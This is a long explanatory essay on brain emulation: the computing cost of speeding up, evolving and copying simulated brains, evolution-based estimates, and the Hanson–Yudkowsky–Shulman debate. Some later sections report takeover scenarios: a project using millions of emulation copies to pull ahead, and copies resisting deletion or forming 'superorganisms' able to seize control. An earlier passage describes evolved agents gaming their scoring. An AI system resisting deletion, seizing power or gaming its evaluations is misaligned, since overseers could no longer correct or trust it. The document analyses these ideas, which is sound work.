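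Distilled networks have a clear advantage over sparse spiking models on present hardware because, as ordinary artificial networks, they can use the H100's fastest circuits. These circuits multiply dense blocks of numbers about seven times faster than the chip does other 16-bit arithmetic, but sparse spiking models cannot use them.

If compression reduced a brain model's computing needs to Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight H100s could do the arithmetic in real time even without those circuits. They would fit in a single server, so messages would not have to cross a large network. It is unknown whether the model would also fit in their 640 gigabytes of memory. If it did, and if its time steps were long enough, a modest number of extra chips could plausibly run it ten or more times faster than real time. This is a reason to try, but not a forecast, because nobody has compressed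 a brain model that far.

### Work that cannot be hurried

A faster mind still has to wait for the rest of the world. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on thinking, and only the thinking speeds up by a factor of N, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If thinking takes up 70 percent of a project, a mind running five times faster would finish the project about 2.3 times as fast, and one running a hundred times faster would finish it about 3.3 times as fast. Speeding up the mind further would help little, because the other 30 percent of the project would still take as long as before.

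The limit is strictest for biology. The neurons that researchers would grow to measure the rules of learning take one to three months to mature, however fast the experimenter thinks. AI research also depends on experiments that occupy computers for days or weeks. A week-long training run would feel like five weeks to a researcher running at five times real time. The researcher could work on something else meanwhile, or the builders could pause the brain model to save computing, but the result would arrive no sooner.

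Learning to act in the physical world has the same problem. A robot arm moves and a cup falls at the usual speed, so a mind running on an analogue chip at a thousand times real time would experience a one-second movement as nearly 17 minutes. Digital models can slow down to match the robot, but then they learn no faster than an animal would.

A sped-up brain model has to wait for its virtual body unless the body's simulation runs just as fast. Eon's fly brain model exchanged signals with its simulated body every 15 milliseconds. At 100 times real time, the brain model, body and surroundings would have to complete each exchange in 150 microseconds. Simpler surroundings make this easier but give the model less to learn.

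## Evolving simulated brains by selection

A fast copy of a fly's brain still has only a fly's abilities. To get more from it, the builders could imitate evolution by making many altered versions, keeping the ones that do best, and repeating. Computer scientists call this neuroevolution when it is applied to neural networks. Researchers have evolved small networks that forage and hunt in simple virtual worlds. With larger brains, the main difficulty is the amount of computation required. A million generations of fly-sized brains would take about as much computation as training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A single generation of human-sized brains could take 100,000 times as much.

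### One generation

Each generation has six steps:

1. Encode each brain as a genome, the description that mutation acts on.
2. Copy the genomes with random changes, and perhaps combine parts of two parents.
3. Grow a brain from each new genome.
4. Let each brain live and learn in a simulated body and world.
5. Score each life with a fitness function.
6. Keep the genomes with the best scores as parents of the next generation.

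The fourth step is a problem for most existing brain models because their synapses never change. Selection among such models can improve reflexes but not learning. Selection might still help supply the missing learning rules. The spike-order rule described earlier has only four constants for each kind of synapse, and the builders could mutate those constants and keep the brains that learn best.

The builders must also decide what a child inherits. Animals do not pass on the synaptic changes that make up their memories, but a computer can copy a parent's brain as it was when the parent died. Each generation then doesn't have to learn everything again. Copying the brain this way also weakens selection for fast learning, because a brain that already knows the task can score well without learning.

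### Listing synapses or growing them

A direct encoding lists every synapse, so a connectome can serve as the first genome almost unchanged. In a fly, a typical mutation then changes one of 50 million synapses, and most such changes make no noticeable difference. Enlarging the brain is also laborious, because a direct encoding must specify the connections of every added neuron, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

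An indirect encoding contains rules for growing a brain, so one mutation can enlarge a whole region or change how two cell types connect. Zador's work on the genomic bottleneck suggests that a short genome can specify a useful network. But nobody knows the rules that would regrow a particular fly's brain, so builders who started from a connectome would have to fit rules to it and would lose some detail.

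A compromise is to keep the mapped wiring and mutate the values that all neurons or synapses of the same type share. The fly visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues has only 734 such values. This makes the search much smaller but rules out new wiring.

### How much selection can add in a generation

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, gives the example of a species in which half the animals have blue eyes and half have brown. If selection leaves only blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. He argues that if each pair has N offspring, a species can gain at most about

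log₂(N/2) bits per generation

over the long run. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. In a stable population only two of the N survive to breed, so survival amounts to choosing one in N/2.

The same reasoning applies to simulated brains. If the builders use mutation alone and keep the best 100 of 10,000 brains, they choose one in 100, and selection adds at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per generation. A population 100 times larger, with the same number of parents, would only double this to 13.3 bits. Setting a value to one of 256 levels takes eight bits. The table shows how many generations it would take to set every value at 6.6 bits per generation.

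| What mutation changes | Number of values | Bits | Minimum generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values shared by type, fly visual model | 734 | about 5,900 | about 900 |
| Strength of every synapse in a fly's brain | 50 million | 400 million | about 60 million |

A copied brain already contains much of this information, so selection only has to supply the changes. Nobody knows how many bits of change it would take to turn a fly's brain into one that can do research.

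Recombination may greatly raise the limit. The physicist David MacKay modelled a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good bits. The population doubles in every generation and the less fit half dies. It gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but roughly √G bits with recombination. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) restates both results.

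The difference comes from how much the genomes vary. The number of good bits in a random genome has a standard deviation of √G/2, and removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Recombination shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain a similar amount. Without recombination, the population soon consists of near-copies of a few successful genomes and can improve only through new mutations. For a genome of 50 million bits (one for each synapse in a fly's brain), half of them good at the start, mutation alone would take about 25 million generations, while recombination would take roughly 10,000.

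Worden rejects MacKay's model because it treats fitness as a sum. He thinks fitness is at least a product, since a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails. This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's selection depends only on rank, and ranking brains by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. The model has more difficulty when one missing part makes the whole score zero, or when a change helps in one brain and harms in another. For example, strengthening the synapse from A to B may help if B excites C but do damage if B inhibits C. Brains have many such interactions, so the true rate for evolving them probably lies between the two limits.

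The low limit is also uncertain. Worden concedes that his proof is not rigorous. An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay that argued for a similar limit, reports that a simple simulation with recombination failed to match the essay's result. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a general bound in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* and find that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each part of the genome.

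This gives builders a reason to use recombination and an encoding in which many values each have a small effect. Variants of a single connectome suit recombination because their neurons correspond, so a child can take its visual system from one parent and its motor circuits from the other. Networks evolved from separate random starts lack this correspondence.

Ordinary machine learning gets much more information from each trial than selection does. A training program calculates which direction to change every parameter to reduce the error, while selection produces only one score for a brain's whole simulated life. Selection has the advantage when nobody can calculate those directions, for example when a mutation alters the rules by which the brain grows.

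### What a run would cost

The computation for one generation is

P × n × c × T

where P is the number of brains, n the neurons in each, c the FLOP/s per neuron and T the simulated lifetime in seconds. The table uses 10,000 brains and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, the upper figure in the 2025 report's range for a mouse. Applying it to flies and humans is an assumption.

| | Fly-sized brains | Human-sized brains |
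|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each | 140,000 | 86 billion |
| Simulated lifetime | 1 hour | 20 years |
| One life | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| One generation | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| A million generations | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Elapsed time at real-time speed | 114 years | 20 million years |

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the fly run. The fly run could still need a few hundred times as many chip-hours, because language models train on a chip's fastest circuits, often at a third or more of peak speed, while large brain simulations have reached only 1 or 2 percent of peak on slower circuits. Simpler neurons would offset part of this difference. With event-driven synapses and integrate-and-fire neurons that fire once a second, simulating a fly's brain takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic assumed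 in the table.

Time is harder to save because each generation has to wait for the one before it. The Loihi 2 version of the fly brain runs at 19 times real time, which would cut the 114 years to six. But 10,000 brains would occupy 120,000 chips, and the weights in that version are frozen. The simulated bodies and worlds would also have to run just as fast.

An hour of simulated life is enough to test whether a fly can find food, but hardly enough to test whether it can learn a route and remember it the next day. Scores also depend partly on luck, since one variant may start beside the food. If luck makes scores vary by 10 percent and a mutation improves them by 1 percent, the builders need about 100 lives per variant to shrink the random error in the average to the size of the improvement. The test must have the right difficulty too, because if every brain fails or every brain passes, the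 builders cannot tell which variants are better.

Evolving human brains this way is out of reach. Simulating one 20-year human life would take ten times as much computation as the whole fly run. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour, it would cost about $7 billion, and a generation of 10,000 would cost $70 trillion. Running 2,000 emulations at a time on all the world's AI chips, one generation would take a century. Even if each brain were compressed to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a generation would take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 300 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Selection among human-sized brains would therefore require far fewer brains and far shorter tests, and there are also moral objections to breeding and discarding emulated people.

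### Replaying the evolution of intelligence

Biological evolution produced human intelligence, so the computation needed to repeat it is a rough upper estimate of what the search could require. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, based their estimate on the number of neurons in the world. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They concluded that simulating these neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would require a computer running at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

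The stated inputs do not seem to produce the lower figure. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time, which takes 10³⁴ times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year replay |
|---|---|---|
| Models that merge groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ FLOP/s |
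| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s |
| Detailed multi-compartment neurons | 1–12 billion | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ FLOP/s |

To reach 10³¹, each neuron would have to take one operation every 17 minutes. The low end should probably be 10³⁴.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists the four kinds of comparison, or anchors, that she used: the computation a brain does in one lifetime, the computation needed to train a network as powerful as a brain, the computation needed to train a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. She put the evolution anchor, her upper bound, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A year at 10³⁴ FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the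 corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range nearly matches her estimate. The uncorrected low end would be about 300 times lower than hers.

Both are far beyond present hardware. The 40 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 could do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at peak, not counting their fastest circuits. The least demanding replay would need two trillion times that rate for a year.

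### What an engineer could leave out

Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as metabolism and the arms races between parasites and immune systems. The extra food and slower growth that intelligence required often outweighed its advantages, and in deadly surroundings few animals lived long enough to benefit from learning. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies, set gradually harder tests, and let a language model propose promising changes, as some developers do when they evolve computer code.

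Shulman and Bostrom say that, as far as anyone knows, the computation needed could be cut by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A cut of 10 would leave even the least demanding replay of evolution about 200 times too large for the world's AI chips, while a cut of 25 would bring the most demanding one within reach. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the search is feasible.

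Starting from a copied brain also saves only part of the search. The ancestors of flies and humans separated about 560 million years ago or earlier, so starting from a fly's brain would skip less than half of the billion years of evolution. The ancestors of mice separated from ours within about the last 100 million years, so starting from a mouse's brain would skip around 90 percent, which shortens the search by only one order of magnitude.

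Even simulating only the six million years of evolution since our common ancestor with chimpanzees would take a lot of computation if selection were no more efficient than in nature. Shulman and Bostrom put the pre-agricultural human population at under 10 million, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all. Simulating that many neurons for the whole period, at 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, would take up to 8 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

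### The cost of a world

These estimates cover only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation of neurons must also include the environment that produces those stimuli. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s and thinks simulating a planet like Earth might take vastly more.

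Simulating the environment adds proportionally more computation when the brain is small. A fly's brain at 4 million FLOP/s per neuron needs about as much computation as Minecraft, so giving each fly its own world of that quality would roughly double the total. For a human-sized brain, the same world would add almost nothing. But many insects have only a few thousand neurons. Simulating 3,000 very simple neurons takes 3 million FLOP/s, and a Minecraft world for each such insect would take over 100,000 times more computation than its brain. Many animals can share a world, which reduces the computation per brain, so Sempere's objection probably raises the evolution anchor by an unknown amount.

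Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated world needs to be realistic. Programs already develop in game tournaments and symbolic mathematics, and an artificial setting designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulating physics, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important parts of evolution at real-time speed could take millions of years.

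Simple worlds have their own drawback, though. Natural selection tested animals on consequences that took years to appear, such as whether stored food lasted the winter or whether an ally returned a favour. A test that ends after an hour cannot reward a plan that takes a year to work, and a researcher needs to plan long-term.

### Was Earth lucky?

The replay estimates assume that the search would succeed again, but one success does not show that it would. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved there, yet a builder who repeated Earth's evolution once would almost certainly fail. Observers will find intelligence in their own past however hard it was to evolve, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts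 intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so finding it is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways of reasoning about this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random sample of the people who exist. Being in the first ten rooms is certain under heads and has a 1 percent chance under tails, so she should believe heads with probability 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence makes worlds with more people more likely. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

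The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. It favours this view so strongly that hardly any evidence could outweigh it. Some philosophers accept this, while others reasonably object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the biological record matters, and it is somewhat reassuring. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools, and their ancestors separated from ours long ago. The observation selection effect does not require intelligent animals outside our own line of descent, so the evolution of an animal as clever as a crow from the wormlike ancestor was probably not a freak event.

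Timing provides separate evidence. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and might have stayed habitable for about another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share on which it appears as early as it did here is therefore

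(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

or about 21 percent for seven hard steps and 1 percent for twenty. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. The model assumes that the steps come in a fixed order and that no catastrophe undoes them.

The unlikely step could still have come earlier. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and some obscure feature of its neurons may have been both essential for later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. In that case, copying a brain would have an advantage over evolving one from nothing, because a faithful copy of a fly or a mouse would include the feature without anyone having to understand it, unless the builders had simplified it away. Copying such a brain would not help if the unlikely step came later, between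 animals like crows and humans.

### What researchers have evolved

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large experiment, with more than 60,000 agents on a grid of about a million squares. A small network with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory controls each agent. The agents must collect water, energy and biomass (food that they also need for making offspring). An agent that has collected enough can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its own with a small random change to every weight. The experiment has no recombination, no learning within a lifetime and no fitness function, so selection happens only because agents that gather more leave more descendants.

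In one world, a beach beside water, agents at first thrived in the water and died when they wandered inland. Their deaths moved food from the water to the land. In a typical run on a 256 × 256 grid, agents without a sense of direction never learned to bring the food back, and the last one died after about 185,000 time steps. After about 150,000 steps, agents with a built-in compass began to walk inland, eat and return to the water. This behaviour appeared in every run with a compass on grids of that size or larger. Populations in smaller worlds were more likely to die out before it appeared.

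Agents that could see the squares around them spent less time moving and more time eating than blind ones. They attacked less often, but about three-quarters of their attacks killed another agent.

Running the largest worlds for two million steps took only about ten hours on one H100. Even if 60,000 agents had used all 25,000 parameters at every step, their networks would have needed only about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, well under 1 percent of what the chip could do in that time. Almost all the chip's capacity went to simulating the world, moving data or waiting, which supports Sempere's point for animals with small brains.

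The agents are far simpler than a fly, whose brain has at least 2,000 times as many synapses as their networks have parameters. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that Aaron Walsman, who led the study at Harvard's Kempner Institute, wants to know what conditions a behaviour needs to appear, and whether something like an octopus would need a huge world to evolve or only a well-designed one. He does not present the study as a way to engineer AI in the near term.

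In 2013 Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer took a small circuit from the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the missing properties of its neurons and synapses. They scored each version on how well it steered towards salt. Many different sets of values worked, as in the fly visual models. Selection can therefore tune a circuit of a few neurons taken from a connectome, but this is far from evolving new abilities in a copied brain.

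### Signs that a run is failing

Selection improves whatever the score measures, which may not be what the builders wanted. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s and scored them on speed, some grew tall and gained their speed by falling over. The same problem could arise with a fly model. If the builders scored it by how strongly the feeding neuron MN9 fired near sugar, a mutation that made MN9 fire all the time would score well, even though the fly would no longer be responding to sugar. To catch this, the builders can keep a second set of tests that never affects selection. If the main score keeps rising while the second stays flat, the gains probably come from a flaw in the scoring.

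Progress can also stop while the population looks healthy. In the beach run with a compass, the agents had cleared the food from the land by 200,000 steps. The population changed little over the remaining 1.8 million steps because nothing in that world rewarded further skill. Progress can stall in another way when the first working design crowds out others with more potential, which Shulman and Bostrom think could have happened with early nervous systems. Builders can watch for this by tracking how many of the original lineages still have descendants, and can keep several populations separate so that one design cannot take over everywhere.

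Brains may also adapt too closely to one world. The Kempner agents that had a compass learned to fetch food in all four runs on an island, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. No such simple rule works around a lake, where only two of four runs succeeded and the other two died out. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that the lack of a simple rule explains the difference. An agent evolved on the island might therefore walk the wrong way beside a lake. Varying the world in every generation makes such shortcuts less useful, but each brain then needs more lives for a reliable score.

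Builders who start from a connectome should also run the same selection on a network with shuffled wiring. If the shuffled population took 5,000 more generations to reach the same scores, at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per generation, mapping the fly's brain would have saved 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of the compute for the million-generation run.

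## Copying, selecting and altering emulated people

A working emulation of a scientist could already do research, so a team that had one would not need to replay evolution. The team could copy the emulation, train the copies in different ways, keep the best one and copy it again. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes doing this with thousands or millions of copies, and deleting those not chosen to free their computers for the next round. Nobody can try this yet, so the case for it is based on arithmetic and on arguments from economics and medicine.

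### How much better the best copy is

Suppose the copies' abilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best copy then lies k standard deviations above the mean, where k depends on the number of copies:

| Copies | k |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |

The team cannot observe ability directly and has to rely on a test. If r is the correlation between test scores and true ability, keeping the top scorer brings an average gain of

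gain = r × k × σ

Suppose different training makes the copies' research output vary with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and scores on a test correlate with that output at 0.6. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the copy with that score would be expected to produce about 0.6 × 3.24 × 5 = 9.7 percent more than average. The top scorer among a million copies would be expected to produce about 14.6 percent more, so testing a thousand times as many copies increases the gain by only half.

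A better test gives the same improvement with far less testing. With an r of 0.9, the best of 1,000 copies would also be 14.6 percent better. If the test's errors are random, giving each copy the test eight times and averaging the scores is enough to reach 0.9, which takes 8,000 tests instead of a million. But repetition does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, a copy that excels at hour-long puzzles may be bad at choosing a problem worth a year's work.

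Running even 1,000 copies for a month would cost about $29 billion at the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour per copy. The world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 copies at once, so selecting among a million would require compression or much cheaper hardware.

### Why the gains shrink

A copy inherits everything its original learned. But after one round of selection, every copy descends from the same winner, so the differences that made selection possible are gone. The second round depends on the new differences the team can create.

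More training will create some differences among copies of the winner, but probably smaller ones, because the winner has already had the best of the teaching methods. If the first round gains 9.7 percent and the spread in each later round is 70 percent of the spread in the round before, the total gain cannot exceed 9.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 32 percent, however many rounds the team runs. If the spread stayed the same, ten rounds would add up to 97 percent.

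Ageing also limits the number of rounds. In *The Age of Em*, the most detailed account of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to peak somewhere between a subjective age of 50 and a few centuries, and then to become less flexible (Hanson, 2016). The team could go back to a younger saved copy, but it would lose what the older one had learned. There is also no obvious way to combine two specialists. If one copy became the best chemist and another the best statistician, the team could try adding together the changes in their synapses, but nobody knows whether the result would have both skills.

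Other people are a richer source of variation. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand humans best suited to the work. If everyone alive were a candidate and suitability followed a bell curve, all thousand would be more than five standard deviations above the mean. The team could test people before scanning anyone, which matters because each further human map would be expensive. But this is largely a one-time gain, because once the team has copied the best people, it has to wait for better ones to grow up.

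Choosing when to copy an emulation offers another one-time gain. Shulman suggests saving an emulation at its most productive moment, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Slate Star Codex, in a review of Hanson's book, quotes an estimate that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 percent per minute. If the loss builds up steadily, someone who works eight hours without a break and then rests for sixteen does the equivalent of 6.1 fresh hours of work a day. A series of copies that each work for one hour does the equivalent of 23.3 hours. This agrees with Shulman's estimate that the method might multiply productivity severalfold, though most of the gain comes from not running the emulation while it rests. The method suits work that divides into short tasks, unlike much research.

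Altering the brain model itself would supply the most new variation, but it is also the riskiest source.

### Hanson's emulation economy

In 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether one project could improve its AI so quickly that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson thought a takeover unlikely if the first powerful artificial minds were emulations.

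He expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Because there are few plausible ways to do it, rivals could follow the first success quickly, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then work on reducing the cost of its emulation. The first few tenfold reductions would come easily, but later ones would come slowly, mostly through many small improvements that competitors could learn about.

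Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart as a precedent. Engelbart's team introduced the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, and he wanted to build tools that would help the team build better tools. He foresaw the main features of modern computing, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a dominant position. Hanson concluded that a few key insights also need thousands of small ones from a large community.

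*The Age of Em* describes the economy that might follow. An employer trains one emulation and copies it as often as needed. Competition among copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of their computers. The economy doubles about once a month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and Hanson attributes this growth more to the rising number of emulations than to innovation. He assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise the minds beyond a limited set of tweaks, so they change little. An economy of emulations could therefore grow extremely fast without containing any mind much more capable than the best humans.

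The prediction that the economy would double every month is the weakest part of this account. Hanson gives two arguments for it. Some 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days, and the farming and industrial eras each grew far faster than the era before, so the next one may too. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), replies that zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow such growth, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate. Emulations also need computer chips, and a 3D printer is a poor model for a chip factory.

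### Shulman on a fast takeoff

Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, thought one project could pull far ahead. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer's salary, the project no longer has to recruit. It can run one emulation at high speed until the emulation has learned the job, then make as many copies as its hardware allows. A government could supply that hardware from its country's data centres. Since thousands of human researchers would have been enough to reach this point, Shulman expected millions of copies to make emulations much cheaper or more capable, which would increase the workforce further.

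Hanson answered with opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $50. If the leader keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up $50 an hour, the same amount a rival would pay to rent one. Yudkowsky and Shulman did not accept this, because the leader may choose not to rent to rivals at all. Hanson's argument is sound once emulations are on the market. Before that, rivals have only human engineers, and the leader has a strong reason to prolong that period.

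How much the leader could do with its head start depends on hardware. With 1 percent of the AI chips expected by the end of 2026, a project could run about 20 human emulations at roughly real time, too few to overtake a field of thousands. But the brain map may well arrive last. Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest. If better chips and compression have made computing a hundred thousand times cheaper by then, the same share would run two million copies. The kind of takeoff Shulman fears therefore becomes more likely the longer brain mapping lags behind computing.

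### Copies that act as one

Shulman also doubted that Hanson's economy would be stable. He imagined a data centre that runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice. When a new programming language appears, copies of another programmer, Bob, learn it first, and the Alices can no longer pay for their computers. They know that the owner is about to delete them all. Shulman argued that the Alices would resist unless someone had very effective ways of controlling them, and that whoever could make millions of people accept deletion could also use them to take control of the world.

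Hanson replied that people in many poor societies have accepted early death and extreme inequality without living under a totalitarian government. He suggested ways to prevent revolts, such as introducing new versions gradually, training each group of copies in several skills so that they do not all become obsolete together, and guaranteeing them retirement at a slower running speed. This retirement may cost more than he assumes. An emulation that runs a thousand times slower needs less arithmetic, but it still has petabytes of synapse data, which the owner would have to move to cheaper storage between steps.

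Two years later Shulman developed the idea of a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members are willing to die for its shared aims. He thinks such groups would outcompete self-interested emulations in an open market. They could run the copy-and-delete experiments without resistance. They could also keep their values stable by testing one copy thoroughly and replacing every worker with a fresh copy of it before experience changed the worker's loyalties. Such a group could staff an army or a police force, or enforce a treaty between countries that do not trust each other.

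In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies with shared values can cooperate a little better, but not that this leads to a single world power. He notes that firms and families share values more than nations do because agreement is hard to maintain on a large scale. Workers who keep returning to one saved state cannot adapt to different jobs, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He argues that contracts and property rights would bring most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs.

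This disagreement matters less than it seems for a selection programme. In Hanson's account, most emulations at any time are short-lived copies that do a task of a few hours and then end or retire. Both men therefore assume that people willing to be copied and deleted exist and that competition will favour them. Caplan argues, as neither man emphasises, that if employers choose whom to copy, they will choose humble workaholics who obey without complaint, and the result will be far less human than Hanson's book suggests. Those may also be the wrong people for research, which often depends on someone refusing to accept what everyone else believes.

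### Altering the brain itself

Shulman would also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery and genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to improve it.

New neurons need connections. Adding one percent more neurons to a human brain would mean adding 860 million cells and at least 1.7 trillion synapses, and nobody knows where those synapses should go. A cautious builder could duplicate existing neurons along with their inputs, then halve the strength of all the outputs, so that the rest of the brain received the same signals as before. But each neuron and its copy would behave identically until noise or learning made them differ, and an adult brain might never put the extra cells to new use.

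Changing the brain's chemistry involves far fewer numbers, since one value can control how strongly a neuromodulator acts on a whole class of neurons. The builder could also speed up learning by raising the constants in the learning rules, but this risks making the brain forget what it already knows. If each new experience moves a synapse 1 percent of the way towards a new value, 37 percent of the old value remains after 100 experiences. Doubling the rate to 2 percent leaves only 13 percent. Real brains have ways to protect old memories, and the builder would have to adjust those too.

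The medical evidence described earlier is a serious objection to all of this. Common drugs disturb memory and emotion, and they are small interventions compared with redesigning a learning rule. However, many people stay coherent and productive on such drugs, so the evidence suggests side effects more than collapse. There is reason to doubt that a simple chemical change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, because evolution would probably have found it. But an emulation avoids some of the constraints on evolution, such as the need for extra food.

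The best argument for trying alterations is that the team can reset an emulation and repeat the experiment. It can save a copy, alter one value, and give the altered copy and an unaltered twin the same month of work. Suppose the alteration raises output by 1 percent. In an ordinary trial on people whose output has a standard deviation of 15 percent, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the differences between twins had a standard deviation of only 3 percent, about 70 pairs would be enough.

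Resetting does not help with harm that appears slowly. A one-month trial would miss a change that causes psychosis after five years, and a trial long enough to catch it would take five years unless the emulation ran faster than real time. Yudkowsky warned in the debate that emulated people might all slowly go insane in the same way. A workforce copied from one altered mind would be especially vulnerable because every copy would share the fault. The team could keep unaltered older versions to examine the new ones, as Shulman suggests, but it would lose years of learning if it had to return to them.

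Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand it well enough to upgrade it. This is doubtful for the early efficiency gains. Event-driven computation, for example, avoids most of the arithmetic without requiring any understanding of how the brain thinks.

### The moral objection

When Hanson described projects cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane, Yudkowsky objected that an economist should at least mention that this involves torture and murder. An emulation that behaves like a person may also have feelings like a person's. Resetting a copy that has spent a month in terror allows the experiment to start again, but it doesn't undo the suffering.

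Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, develop the objection through a fictional emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She needs the equivalent of several million years of adjustments before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about a million more before she can think coherently. The company then secretly places her in staged situations to test whether she is safe. Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance it has interests. They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems, though they do not claim that creating them ethically is impossible.

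Hanson replies mainly by appealing to consent. He saw nothing obviously wrong with experimenting on a willing emulation, or on a copy of oneself. This argument is strongest for a healthy adult who agrees to end after an hour. In *The Age of Em*, such copies ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether they should die. Shulman adds that people disagree about what survival requires. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

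Consent does much less to justify the experiments that selection and alteration need. A copy that has lived for a year has a year of memories and friendships that no other copy shares. An altered copy may remember agreeing and now want to stop, or may be too ill to say so. The first, faulty emulations of any human brain would be in Emma's position, since the volunteer agreed to the scan while healthy and the emulations themselves never agreed to anything.

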